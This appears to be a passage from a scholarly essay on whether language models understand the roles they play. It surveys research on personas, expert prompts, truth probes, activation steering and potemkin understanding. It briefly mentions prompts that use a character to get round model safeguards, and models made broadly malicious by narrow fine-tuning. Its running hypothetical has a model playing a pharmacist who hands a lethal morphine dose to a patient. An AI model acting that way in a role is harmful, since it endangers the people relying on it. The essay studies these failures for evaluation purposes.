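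Chalmers thinks these quasi-agents are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not abstract models or pieces of hardware. In his view, each step in a conversation inherits the record of the steps before it, and the user is talking to the resulting thread. In a comment on the Substack page pauldfr, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes a similar view that he and Harvey Lederman defend, on which each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. He worries that much of the talk about personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that would fit the whole model. The model itself could still be the one that understands, though. Goldstein and Levinstein defend attributing beliefs and desires to language models against several sceptical arguments, focusing more on the models' internal representations than on their dispositions to act.

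Congdon objects that a single instruction can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, its apparent values reverse immediately. If the user tells it to act as a Python interpreter, the person they were talking to disappears, although the conversation thread continues. Congdon concludes that such states are predictions that depend on the context, and that calling them a psychology doesn't help much.

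The distinction between model and character is a good reason not to treat a character's values as the model's, but a weaker reason to deny that the model has the character's knowledge. A pharmacist and a competent poisoner have opposite aims in using morphine, but both need the same arithmetic to work out the dose. If a model gets the arithmetic right in both roles, something stayed the same when the character's aims were reversed, and the model is the natural place to look for it.

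### Two players or four minds

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the companion who seems to be present throughout a conversation is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) quote his argument in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Each step in the conversation is a separate processing event, and data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might handle three successive steps. Many models also send different inputs through different sub-networks. Only the textual record of the conversation connects the steps. Birch allows that a model might have a momentary mental state during one step, but he denies that the steps add up to a lasting character with a mind.

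*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers with an example from Chalmers. An Amazon shopping cart also runs on machines around the world, but customers don't conclude that they have no cart. Keeling and Street discuss Birch's case of a doctor who takes over from another and has the first doctor's clinical notes. They accept that the two doctors are not psychologically continuous, but point out that two running copies of a model, unlike the doctors, have identical dispositions.

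Birch's argument matters less for roles than for companions, because a role, unlike a person, can pass to a successor. A doctor who takes over at night and reads the notes may understand the role as well as the doctor who has gone home. Continuity matters mainly for duties that last, such as keeping a promise to ring a patient back, and a second copy of the model can keep that promise if the record includes it.

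Keeling and Street go further and argue that a character may have a mind. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every detail. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. A person who follows the gliders can predict a lot without calculating what every cell will do. Similarly, on this view, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is an efficient, accurate and robust way to predict its behaviour.

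They first apply this to a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at bards who speak out of turn. Callum plays Cadenza, a subservient bard who answers every question with a meandering treatise on the meaning of life. Callum can predict the Queen's next line from the Queen's desire for order at court, but not by examining Roberta's neurons. The Queen's desires seem to be part of a real pattern, and so do Cadenza's. The game would then involve four minds, those of the two players and the two characters.

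Keeling and Street think that two minds explain the game better. Roberta wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about what the Queen is like, and from these Callum can predict everything he could predict from the Queen's desires. The explanation with two minds is simpler, and it also predicts more because it still applies when nobody is playing. If Cadenza began to talk about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, Roberta might drop the Queen's voice and ask Callum about the rules, which would make sense for Roberta but not for the Queen.

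They argue that a conversation with a language model is different because nobody stands behind the character as Roberta stands behind the Queen. Several copies of a model, or several different models, may write one character's lines. They also cite Marks and colleagues' observation that when models are not in a conversation, they produce text with no sign of a unified psychology.

The user isn't doing all the pretending either, because an assistant's replies can show that a guess about its character was wrong. Two users who disagree about whether it will refuse a request can make the request and see. This isn't true of Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If a second castaway arrived and the two men separately tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from his supposed thoughts, they would have no reason to agree, because nothing the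 ball did could show that either was wrong. Keeling and Street conclude that the assistant's character plausibly has a mind if Dennett's view of minds is right, which they don't try to prove. They leave open whether it is conscious.

Their case for ruling out the model seems the weakest part of the argument. They rely on what Marks and colleagues found outside conversations, but in the coin test from the same work, the assistant's preference affected text that the assistant was not supposed to write. This makes it harder to say that the psychology belongs to the character alone, though it isn't enough to show that the model has a mind behind the character.

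The Dungeons and Dragons argument also counts against attributing minds to most characters that users create with a role instruction. Keeling and Street concede that "You are a pirate" may create a character so thin that attributing a mind to it explains nothing, since the instruction and the model's training already account for the pirate clichés. "You are a pharmacist" is just as short. The default assistant is a much more detailed and stable character, and it sometimes appears during role-play. Lu and colleagues' models, for example, offered legal help as a lawyer and also said that they were language models, which an assistant playing a lawyer might well say but a lawyer wouldn't. By Keeling and Street's standard, then, the assistant is a better candidate for a mind than the lawyer it plays.

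Dung and Thormann (2026) describe "a zoo of positions" according to which models merely play roles, and ask what evidence would distinguish role play from genuine agency. Lapses like the lawyer's are useful evidence because they show that something other than the role affects the output. If a model kept up a detailed character through a long conversation with no such lapses, there would be less reason to think that the assistant, rather than the character, is the one that understands.

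### What this does to the argument from versatility

The argument from versatility applies only to something that takes many roles, so it can apply to the model but not to a pharmacist character, which has only one. Similarly, a theatre company can show range through ten actors who each play only one part well. The model's successes as a pharmacist, a judge and a poet all come from the same parameters, so they can count as evidence about one thing but are not independent of one another.

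The default assistant could also be what understands the roles, if it plays the other characters. Its breadth would then be more like an actor's, and a good performance as a surgeon may mainly show that it understands acting. If the conversation is what understands, the user may deserve part of the credit. A nurse who describes a patient precisely will probably get better advice than a frightened parent would from the same model under the same instruction.

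Whether we attribute understanding to the model or the character also affects how we should interpret a failure. The barber-surgeon's ignorance of medicine is not evidence that the model shares it, and neither is Bob's ignorance of the Olympics results. A success is more informative. If a character correctly answers an expert's new questions, and neither the user nor a search engine supplied the answers, the model must have been able to produce them.

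But a model may use an ability when playing one character and not when playing another. As an examiner, it might explain exactly when a pharmacist should refuse a prescription. As a patient, it might describe the fear of a night without pain relief. Yet as a pharmacist, it might hand over 100 mg of morphine to a man who has never taken an opioid. The model would have all the knowledge needed to handle the prescription, but the pharmacist character would not be using it. It would be misleading to say that this system understands the pharmacist's role when it plays a pharmacist, because the five abilities depend on one another and the man needs the pharmacist to apply them together to his prescription.

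A tester who wants to know what the model can do should therefore give it the same case under several role instructions and compare the answers. A hospital that plans to let patients consult the pharmacist character should test that character, with the instruction and software the patients will use, rather than rely on a good result from the examiner character.

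## What a role instruction changes inside a model

Telling a model "You are an expert pharmacist" leaves its parameters unchanged, so the model still lacks any drug facts it never learned. But the instruction could help it use what it did learn. Pharmacists write more accurately about drugs than most people do, so a model that predicts a pharmacist's words should get more doses right than one that predicts a random person's.

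### Whether expert instructions make answers more accurate

According to Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles and found no reliable benefit from assigning them. Hu and colleagues told models to act as experts in fields such as mathematics, coding and the humanities, and accuracy fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. It was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest expert instruction and 66.3% with the longest. They also asked Mistral 7B an open-ended question about the probability that two dice total at least three. With no role, it correctly answered 35/36. Told to act as a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes with a total below three, although there is only one.

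When another model marked open-ended answers out of ten, the same expert instructions raised the marks in five of eight categories, by 0.60 in science and technology, for example, but lowered them by 0.65 in coding. Hu and colleagues think the science instruction produces a structured layout, which the marking model scores higher, without adding any facts. When a model drafting an email to ask a supervisor for feedback on a report was told to act as an expert writer, it added a subject line, a greeting and a list of points, and its mark rose from 7 to 9. The model adapted the form of its answer, and a lay user might well mistake that for expertise.

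Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found more favourable results for expert instructions. They tested nine models on 27 tasks with definite answers, in subjects from law to number theory. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the instruction helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. But in many tasks, models did about equally well whether they were told to be an expert in the right subject, a neighbouring one or an unrelated one.

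Details that should not affect a model's accuracy sometimes did. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. They used the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so a typical user would see a somewhat smaller effect.

The character also had one of six levels of schooling, from uneducated to graduate level. Each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, or about 3.5 points from bottom to top. Real people at the two ends would differ far more on university-level chemistry. A model told that it never went to school therefore keeps most of its ability to answer, which helps a user who wants correct answers but makes the portrayal less accurate.

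Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) claim the largest benefit in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, with gains of up to 44 points across 20 models and seven sets of questions. They combined the expert role with an instruction to think step by step, and compared this prompt with the plain question and with the step-by-step instruction alone. On algebra problems with five options, Google's Gemma 3 12B rose 44 points, from 23% with the step-by-step instruction alone to 67% with the role added.

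That gain probably has little to do with algebra. Without a role, the model scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, yet it solved 86% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Khan and colleagues scored each reply by taking the first thing that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. This method could mark a reply wrong if it mentioned option A in its working and then settled on D, so an instruction that changed only the layout of the replies could raise the score a great deal. Other scores in the same study fell. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, dropped from 73% to 40% on elementary science questions when given a role from the predefined list.

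These studies suggest that telling a model it is an expert changes how it answers much more than what it can work out. The models tested were mostly small, and the strongest, GPT-4.1, is now well behind the best available. Newer models may be steadier. Hu and colleagues found that models trained on long chains of reasoning improved at coding and science no matter which expert the instruction named, so even in those models the benefit didn't come from the named expertise. If a model would have given the same diagnosis without being told it was a doctor, a correct diagnosis is some evidence that it knows medicine but hardly any that it understands the doctor's role.

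### How a truth probe works

Some roles call for false statements. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists of the time believed filled space. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) investigates whether the role changes only what the model says or also what it treats as true.

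As a network reads a statement, each of its layers represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Sturgeon and colleagues took the list $h$ at the last token of each statement, where the network has read the whole of it. They did this for 800 true and 800 false statements, and then fitted a probe that computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting adjusts both so that true statements score high and false ones score low. The probe can then score statements that weren't used to fit it. To compare models, the experimenters rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

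A high probe score doesn't necessarily mean the model believes the statement. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. They use "belief" as shorthand for the probe's reading together with the model's behaviour when someone challenges it.

They had fitted the probe on plain statements, so they also had to check that it still worked in a chat. In Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models they studied, they read the probe at layer 56 of 80, where a randomly chosen true statement in chat format scored above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time. At layers 24 to 30 the probe did no better than chance in that format, so the secondary results that come from layer 30 deserve less weight.

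### Darwin and the aether

The study used 15 characters. Ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Sturgeon and colleagues had another model write 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as the one about the aether, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. All 240 are false today, so a probe that responded only to truth should give similar readings for both sets.

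The researchers brought out the characters in several ways. The simplest was a role instruction describing the person, the period, the style of speech and the limits of what the person knew. Another was to start the conversation with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without giving the name. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most thorough method, which this section calls character training, started from a written account of the character's voice and outlook. The researchers trained the model to prefer replies that fitted this account over its usual ones, then trained it again on the character's descriptions of itself.

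With a role instruction, Llama answered every question about its identity in character, so the method did produce the role. But the internal change was small. The instruction didn't move the falsehoods that a character would accept into the range of true statements. Even fine-tuning raised their score by only 0.05, to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while true statements that the characters would also have accepted scored 0.86. Most of that 0.43 was probably there before the training, because a discarded theory sounds more plausible than an outright mistake.

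However, once the model was playing a character, the probe's scores fell less for falsehoods the character would accept than for those the character would reject. On the probe's original scale, which isn't comparable with the scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.86 with a role instruction and 0.93 with fine-tuning. Its direction was the same for all 15 characters under both methods.

Sturgeon and colleagues then challenged the characters. They put one of the accepted falsehoods into the model's previous reply and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the character stood by the claim. In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The results for Llama follow.

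| Training | Defended falsehoods the character would accept | Defended falsehoods the character would reject | Reasoned from the accepted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 14% | 0.5% | 35% |
| Character training | 62% | 13.5% | 70% |

The fine-tuned models defended true statements 65% of the time when the character would also have accepted them, so they weren't simply giving way to any pressure. They often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character.

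Character training also changed the internal scores more than fine-tuning did, raising the scores of accepted falsehoods by 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1. After the training, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice, much like the ones trained on insecure code. In Llama, the medical-advice training raised the scores of falsehoods that deny or praise historical atrocities by 0.28, more than twice the increase from character training. So training can change what a model treats as true, but a role instruction mostly doesn't.

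### Understanding Darwin without agreeing with him

The role instruction didn't shift the model's truth scores, but that isn't evidence that the model fails to understand the character. An actor can play Darwin without believing in the aether, though he has to know that Darwin would have believed in it, and perhaps what else Darwin would have concluded from it. A historian may understand Darwin better than his own neighbours did without sharing his mistakes. Similarly, a model playing a barber-surgeon who offers to bleed a feverish man should still represent bleeding as useless if it plays him well.

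Understanding the character requires some representation of what he would accept, and Sturgeon and colleagues found signs of one. They fitted a second probe to tell the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones, and it was right 95% of the time. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). A good actor would have to keep what someone in the period would endorse separate from what is true, and the model seems to hold these two kinds of information separately.

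This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe can use any difference between the accepted and rejected statements. The accepted ones included superseded scientific theories and the rejected ones included made-up historical events, so a probe that detected only that difference could do well. Llama may also have been representing somebody from the past more than Darwin in particular. When the experimenters gave it facts about the other characters' lives instead of Darwin's, the effect on the truth scores was about three quarters as large. In the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only the right character's facts produced the effect.

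A model may also do badly on the challenge test because it plays the character poorly. In 1882 most physicists accepted the aether, so a well-played Darwin might ask which experts disagreed, or admit that physics wasn't his subject. If he gives up the aether because many experts now reject it, the model has given him twenty-first-century knowledge. A low rate of defence may mean that the model doesn't believe the claim, that it hasn't worked out how the claim looked to Darwin, or both. Character training made the model hold to the character's opinions much more often, but a model can do that by resisting any challenge, without understanding the character.

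Belief matters less for most social roles than for historical figures, since a competent pharmacist and the model that plays her should agree about morphine. But the model needs to separate what she can see from what it has read in the conversation. If a user mentions in an aside that the prescriber is drunk, and then asks for the pharmacist's next line, a model that understands her position won't have her act on the aside.

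### How far a role is from the assistant

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for one property, truth, in 15 characters, whereas Lu and colleagues compared 275 roles to find the main ways in which they differ inside a model. From the 1,200 answers per role, Lu and colleagues kept those in which the model took on the role at least partly. They then averaged the network's internal activity at a middle layer over all the tokens of those answers. This gave one list of numbers per role, or two if the model had given some answers fully in character and others partly as an AI. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the directions along which the lists varied most, in order of how much variation each accounted for. The first 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation.

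In all three models the most important direction had roles such as bard, ghost and bohemian at one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the edge, beside the consultants. On each of the next nine directions it fell somewhere nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

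the average activity of the default assistant minus the average for roles that the model had fully adopted. This closely matched the direction that the statistical technique had found.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the experimenters steered the network by adding a multiple of the direction to its activity while the model was writing. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which a model would normally play while still calling itself an AI. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. When it was told to be a debugger and steered the same way, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma gave itself software-like names more often than human ones, and Llama used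 both about equally. With stronger steering, Llama's and Gemma's writing became theatrical and mystical.

A model steered into the role of an economist from São Paulo may be no better at economics. Lu and colleagues tested steering by asking the characters who they were, and didn't ask them economics questions such as what a central bank should do about inflation. Their result also weakens one sign that a model has properly taken on a role. A model playing a lawyer lapses from the role if it mentions that it is a language model. But if adding one list of numbers to the network can prevent this lapse, then staying in the role is weak evidence that the model knows what a lawyer owes a client.

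In another experiment, they limited how far the models' internal activity could move from the assistant's usual position. The models then gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a character to get round their safeguards. Their scores on general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. This fits the studies of expert instructions, in which the role changed the style of the answers more than the model's ability. The support is modest, though, because ordinary test questions probably keep a model close to the assistant's position anyway.

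The arrangement seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the instructed Gemma model's answers through its base model, they found nearly identical main directions. After they steered base models towards the assistant's end, the models' completions of "My job is to" more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. The persona selection model would predict this.

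Lu and colleagues caution that a single direction may not capture everything that makes up the assistant. Some of it may not lie along a straight line in the network's activity, or may be in the parameters and never appear in the activity they measured. Their list of roles was also incomplete, and none of the three models they studied was among the most capable available or had been trained to reason at length.

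### From a worried parent to a central bank

A role also determines how much of the world someone has to deal with. A parent wants her own child to get better, while a health minister has to think about waiting lists. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in 75 roles at five levels: individuals, groups, organisations, institutions, and nations and global bodies. Examples include a worried parent, a community organiser, a hospital administrator, a central bank governor and the president of the World Bank. The models answered the 240 questions Lu and colleagues had used.

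Qin and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activity for the two smallest levels from the average for the two largest. They left out the middle level, so its position was a fair test of whether the direction represents a scale. In Qwen 3 8B, the five levels' positions along the direction were 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. They were in the right order, but the top two were almost the same. The order was also right in the other three models tested. Five people who had not seen the original labels sorted the roles independently and agreed with 88% of those labels.

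Qin and colleagues tested whether the ordering came from the words written in each role, since a central bank governor says "inflation" more often than a parent does. They gave the network identical text to process after each role instruction, and the ordering largely remained. In a separate set of roles they varied emotion and formality, which did not explain the ordering either. The network thus carries information about the size of a role into its processing of unrelated text. But they accept that size goes along with authority, institutional vocabulary, abstraction and how far ahead a person plans, so their direction may represent any mixture of these.

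The size direction was also nearly the same as the main direction of variation among the 75 roles, and accounted for about half the variation in Qwen 3 8B. Lu and colleagues had found a quite different main direction. Both groups tested Qwen 3 32B, so the difference probably comes from the choice of roles. Lu and colleagues' roles include ghosts and leviathans and vary most in how far they are from an assistant, whereas Qin and colleagues chose roles ranging from parents to the World Bank, which vary most in size. Qin and colleagues call social scale a "representational primitive", which seems too strong, because the direction may be dominant only because they chose the roles to vary in size.

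Steering along the direction changed the answers. Another model rated how large a scale each answer addressed, from 1 to 5. On 12 questions that invited a local answer, steering towards large institutions raised Llama 3.1 8B's rating from 2.0 to 3.2 and Qwen's from 2.2 to 2.7. On 40 general questions about social policy, steering the other way lowered Llama's rating from 4.5 to 3.1, but 17 of its 40 answers broke down. Qwen's rating hardly changed on those questions. Three human judges also compared answers steered in opposite directions. They usually picked the one steered towards large institutions as having the larger scale, but only 64% of the time for Qwen's policy answers.

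Llama's usual answer to how "we" should handle the mental health crisis was research funding and action on poverty. When Qin and colleagues steered the model towards individuals, its answer was to talk to a friend, a teacher or the school nurse. Either answer could be right, depending on who is asking. A hospital administrator must recognise that a question about one child with a fever calls for advice about that child, while a question about a full emergency department calls for more beds or staff. Steering shifts the answers to both questions in the same direction, whether or not that suits each one.

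### From information to its use

A probe can show that a network contains information about a role, and steering can show that some of this information affects what the model writes. Both are evidence that a role instruction changes more than the model's vocabulary. But a system could have orderly internal representations of pharmacists, patients and regulators and still supply 100 mg of morphine to a man who has never taken an opioid. A similar gap between internal information and output appeared in the 22 models whose stated grades of medical evidence did not reflect their internal signals.

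Internal measurements would be more useful if researchers took them while the model was making a decision that its role requires. For example, researchers could train a probe to distinguish safe doses from dangerous ones for a given patient, then read it while the model, playing a pharmacist, handled a dangerous prescription. If the model handed over the tablets even though the probe indicated danger, it probably had the relevant information but failed to use it in the role. If the probe did not indicate danger, the model may never have connected the dose with the patient's records. A hospital might fix the first problem with a better instruction, but the second would be a reason not to use the model at all.

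Even if a probe indicated danger in every dangerous case, the model might still not refuse when playing the pharmacist. A model's behavior in a role does not always match its description of what the role requires, so a tester also has to compare the two.

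## Explaining a role, playing it and judging it

Teachers often check whether a student understands something by asking her to explain it. A student who can define a haiku can usually write one and tell when another has too many syllables. This is because people tend to learn a definition together with examples, and rarely memorise one for no reason. The check works often enough for teachers to rely on it, but it sometimes fails. Students cram for exams, and Ryle's chess player can recite every maxim and still play badly.

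A correct explanation of a role is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person, because the model's training text contains definitions of almost everything. A model that explains a role correctly may still play it badly, or miss the mistakes when asked to judge a performance.

### Keystones and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short examinations work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The paper defines a keystone set as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept.

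In symbols, let $X$ contain every string of text relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that gives 1 to the strings it treats as valid. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct, and $F_h$ contains all the interpretations that humans might have. A keystone set $S \subseteq X$ is then a minimal set for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

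This guarantee covers only human interpretations. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ but differs from it elsewhere. Each $x$ on which they differ is called a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, façades that give an illusion of substance. An exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in some way that people don't.

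In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When the experimenters asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, though it seemed to recognise this when they asked about the result. A model would make the same kind of error in a role if it explained that a safe dose of morphine depends on what the patient is used to, then refused to help the man with cancer.

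### Thirty-two concepts and seven models

To measure how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples as genuine or not, generating examples under set constraints, and editing a passage so that it became an example or stopped being one.

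| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing on the yes-or-no questions would give a rate of about 1. A rate of 0.55 means that the models got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong, rather than more than half.

Even so, models that define a concept correctly and then misuse it 27.5% or 40% of the time have a real weakness. It is harder to say how far they differ from people, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the test to a group of people, though they do give examples of errors that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some of the material was also open to dispute. For the biases, they used 40 posts, labelled by behavioural scientists, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.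 Someone can define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's post shows it.

Defining a concept is also weak evidence of understanding it, since people can memorise a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and also required models to get some classification questions right. This only modestly increased how often the models answered all ten further questions correctly. But that standard is demanding, since a model with a 95% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

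A more basic problem is that the definition does not allow for slips. By this definition, a poet who once miscounts a syllable has an interpretation that differs from $f^*$, and so does not understand haikus. But a model's single wrong answer may be a slip, a misconception or a sign that it has no settled idea of the concept.

Another of their tests helps to separate these. They asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which it was. With the doubling undone again, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was about as bad as the others at using the concepts, so its errors may be more like those of the person with the wrong syllable count, who is consistent but mistaken.

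All seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) describes a related experiment on markets in which sellers compete by choosing locations. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, described the right strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried it out only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini carried it out 7% to 26% of the time, depending on the instructions. Both models usually failed to identify the right strategy, which explains much of this failure, but GPT-4.1-mini's few correct descriptions hardly predicted what it did.

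*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It tested models on problems about structures such as beams and turbine disks, and some of the problems had no valid solution. In both main comparisons, the newer model rejected more of the impossible problems than the older one for all five types of structure. In eight replies, one of the weaker models noticed the flaw, but five of those replies still gave figures for a state that could not exist, such as the forces left in a structure under a load that would already have made it collapse. An engineer who did this would have the knowledge her role requires but would fail at the fifth ability, knowing when to refuse.

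### Recognising who is speaking

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's performance in a role, because human judges are slow and expensive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, argue that a judge has to be able to tell who is speaking before it can assess how well the part is played. Most of their test items contain two lines of dialogue from a novel or a screenplay. Each item names the speaker of the first line, and the model has to pick the speaker of the second from four profiles, three of which resemble the right one. Other items come from videos in which experts explain their subject to people at five levels, from a child to another expert, and the model has to identify the level.

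Most models were right 40% to 60% of the time, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Twenty volunteers, half undergraduates and half doctoral students, averaged 90.8%.

These figures exaggerate the gap, because the researchers chose items that were hard for models. They started with more than 110,000 and kept only the 28,565 on which the model Qwen-max gave the right speaker a probability of 50% or less. The volunteers answered a different sample, drawn from items that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a handicap for the humans, but that assumes people and models find the same things hard, and the study was meant to find items on which they differ. If researchers instead tested models on dialogues that had confused undergraduates, the models might do better than the people. The results do show that thousands of dialogues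 mislead models and that people can read many of them without much trouble.

One error involves a scene from a Harry Potter novel in which Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and then defends his suspicions aloud. Someone replies, in a measured tone, that Harry is getting a bit obsessed. A newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 75% and Ron, the actual speaker, 10%, because the reply seemed too careful for Ron. Zhou and colleagues think a reader can be certain that it is Ron. That is slightly too strong, since people do complain about one friend to another, but Harry's thought is still much better evidence than the tone. The model relied on how the character usually sounds and overlooked what was happening in the scene, as one would expect from a system that is better at form than at content.

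However, three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always had the correct speaker among their top two choices. Models that reason at length before answering did better than those that don't.

### Playing well and recognising badly

People can usually recognise more than they can produce. A theatregoer can tell that an actor is a poor Hamlet without being able to play Hamlet herself. In 2023 Peter West and colleagues proposed that generative models do the reverse and can create things they don't understand well enough to answer questions about. They called this the generative AI paradox. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes research of this kind, in which GPT-4 and other models answered questions about AI-generated content. The researchers concluded that a model's ability to generate content doesn't depend on understanding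 it.

Those models are now outdated, but later work also finds that a model can play a role without recognising it, or recognise it without playing it well. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), models had to work out which strategy a player was following and then continue as that player. They followed the strategy better when they had identified the player correctly. But sometimes they identified the player and still broke the rule linking each move to the situation, and sometimes they followed the rule without naming the right player. A model could also get the overall mix of moves about right while following the wrong rule, so someone who looked only at the totals would think it had understood. Zhou and colleagues tested two models that ByteDance had trained further to play characters, and found them worse at identifying speakers than the models they came from.

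Part of the gap exists because identifying a character is harder than playing one. A model playing Ron can stick to what it handles well, while a model identifying him has to find the one right answer for a line someone else chose. A system that understood Ron fairly well might therefore play him convincingly and still misidentify him in a difficult scene. This also makes a convincing performance weaker evidence of understanding than correct identification in scenes where the style misleads.

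### Whether characters do what they say

An interviewer might ask a character what she would do if her employer cheated a customer, and she might say she would report him. Researchers can then put her in that situation and see what she does.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' descriptions of their own personalities did not reliably predict their behaviour. Giving a model a personality changed its descriptions of itself much more than its behaviour. According to *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Mooney and colleagues found a similar mismatch in assigned roles, where a character's stated beliefs do not govern what it does.

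Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment to find the reason. They stopped 40 stories partway through, wrote a detailed profile of each main character, and had a single model play all of them from that point on. They did this with six models, which gave 240 continuations. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, a judge model classified the action as yielding, holding, pressing, opposing or crossing a line, for example by force or deception. The judge also decided, without seeing the action, which kinds of action would fit the character's profile. Finally, the experimenters removed the profile, leaving only facts such as the character's name, location and memories, and had the model choose again.

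For a decision $d$, let $I_d$ be the kinds of action that fit the profile, $y_d$ the kind the character took, and $y_d^0$ the kind the model chose without the profile. Zhang and colleagues then measure

$$\text{adherence} = P(y_d \in I_d), \qquad \text{efficacy} = P(y_d \in I_d \ \text{and} \ y_d^0 \neq y_d).$$

If a patient nurse's profile suggests holding, and the model holds with or without that profile, the choice counts towards adherence but not efficacy, because the profile made no difference. In about three quarters of the decisions, the model's choice without a profile already fitted the character, and the profile changed the outcome in fewer than one in five.

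In interviews throughout the stories, the characters' average marks for knowledge, relationships and personality were between 87 and 96 out of 100. But a character's marks didn't predict how much its profile affected its choices. In about one decision in six, the model held back where the character would have pressed. Only seven of the 240 continuations ended with somebody achieving a goal, and the most common ending was a standstill in which everybody waited.

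These endings were flat compared with the novelists' own, though novelists have a reason to make their characters bolder than most people. Comparing the endings with each character's profile is fairer, and it suggests that a good interview mainly shows that the model has read the profile. People don't always act as they say they would either, so inconsistency alone is not evidence against understanding. There would be more reason to doubt a model's understanding if it held back in every role, however different the characters were.

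### Villains and a monk

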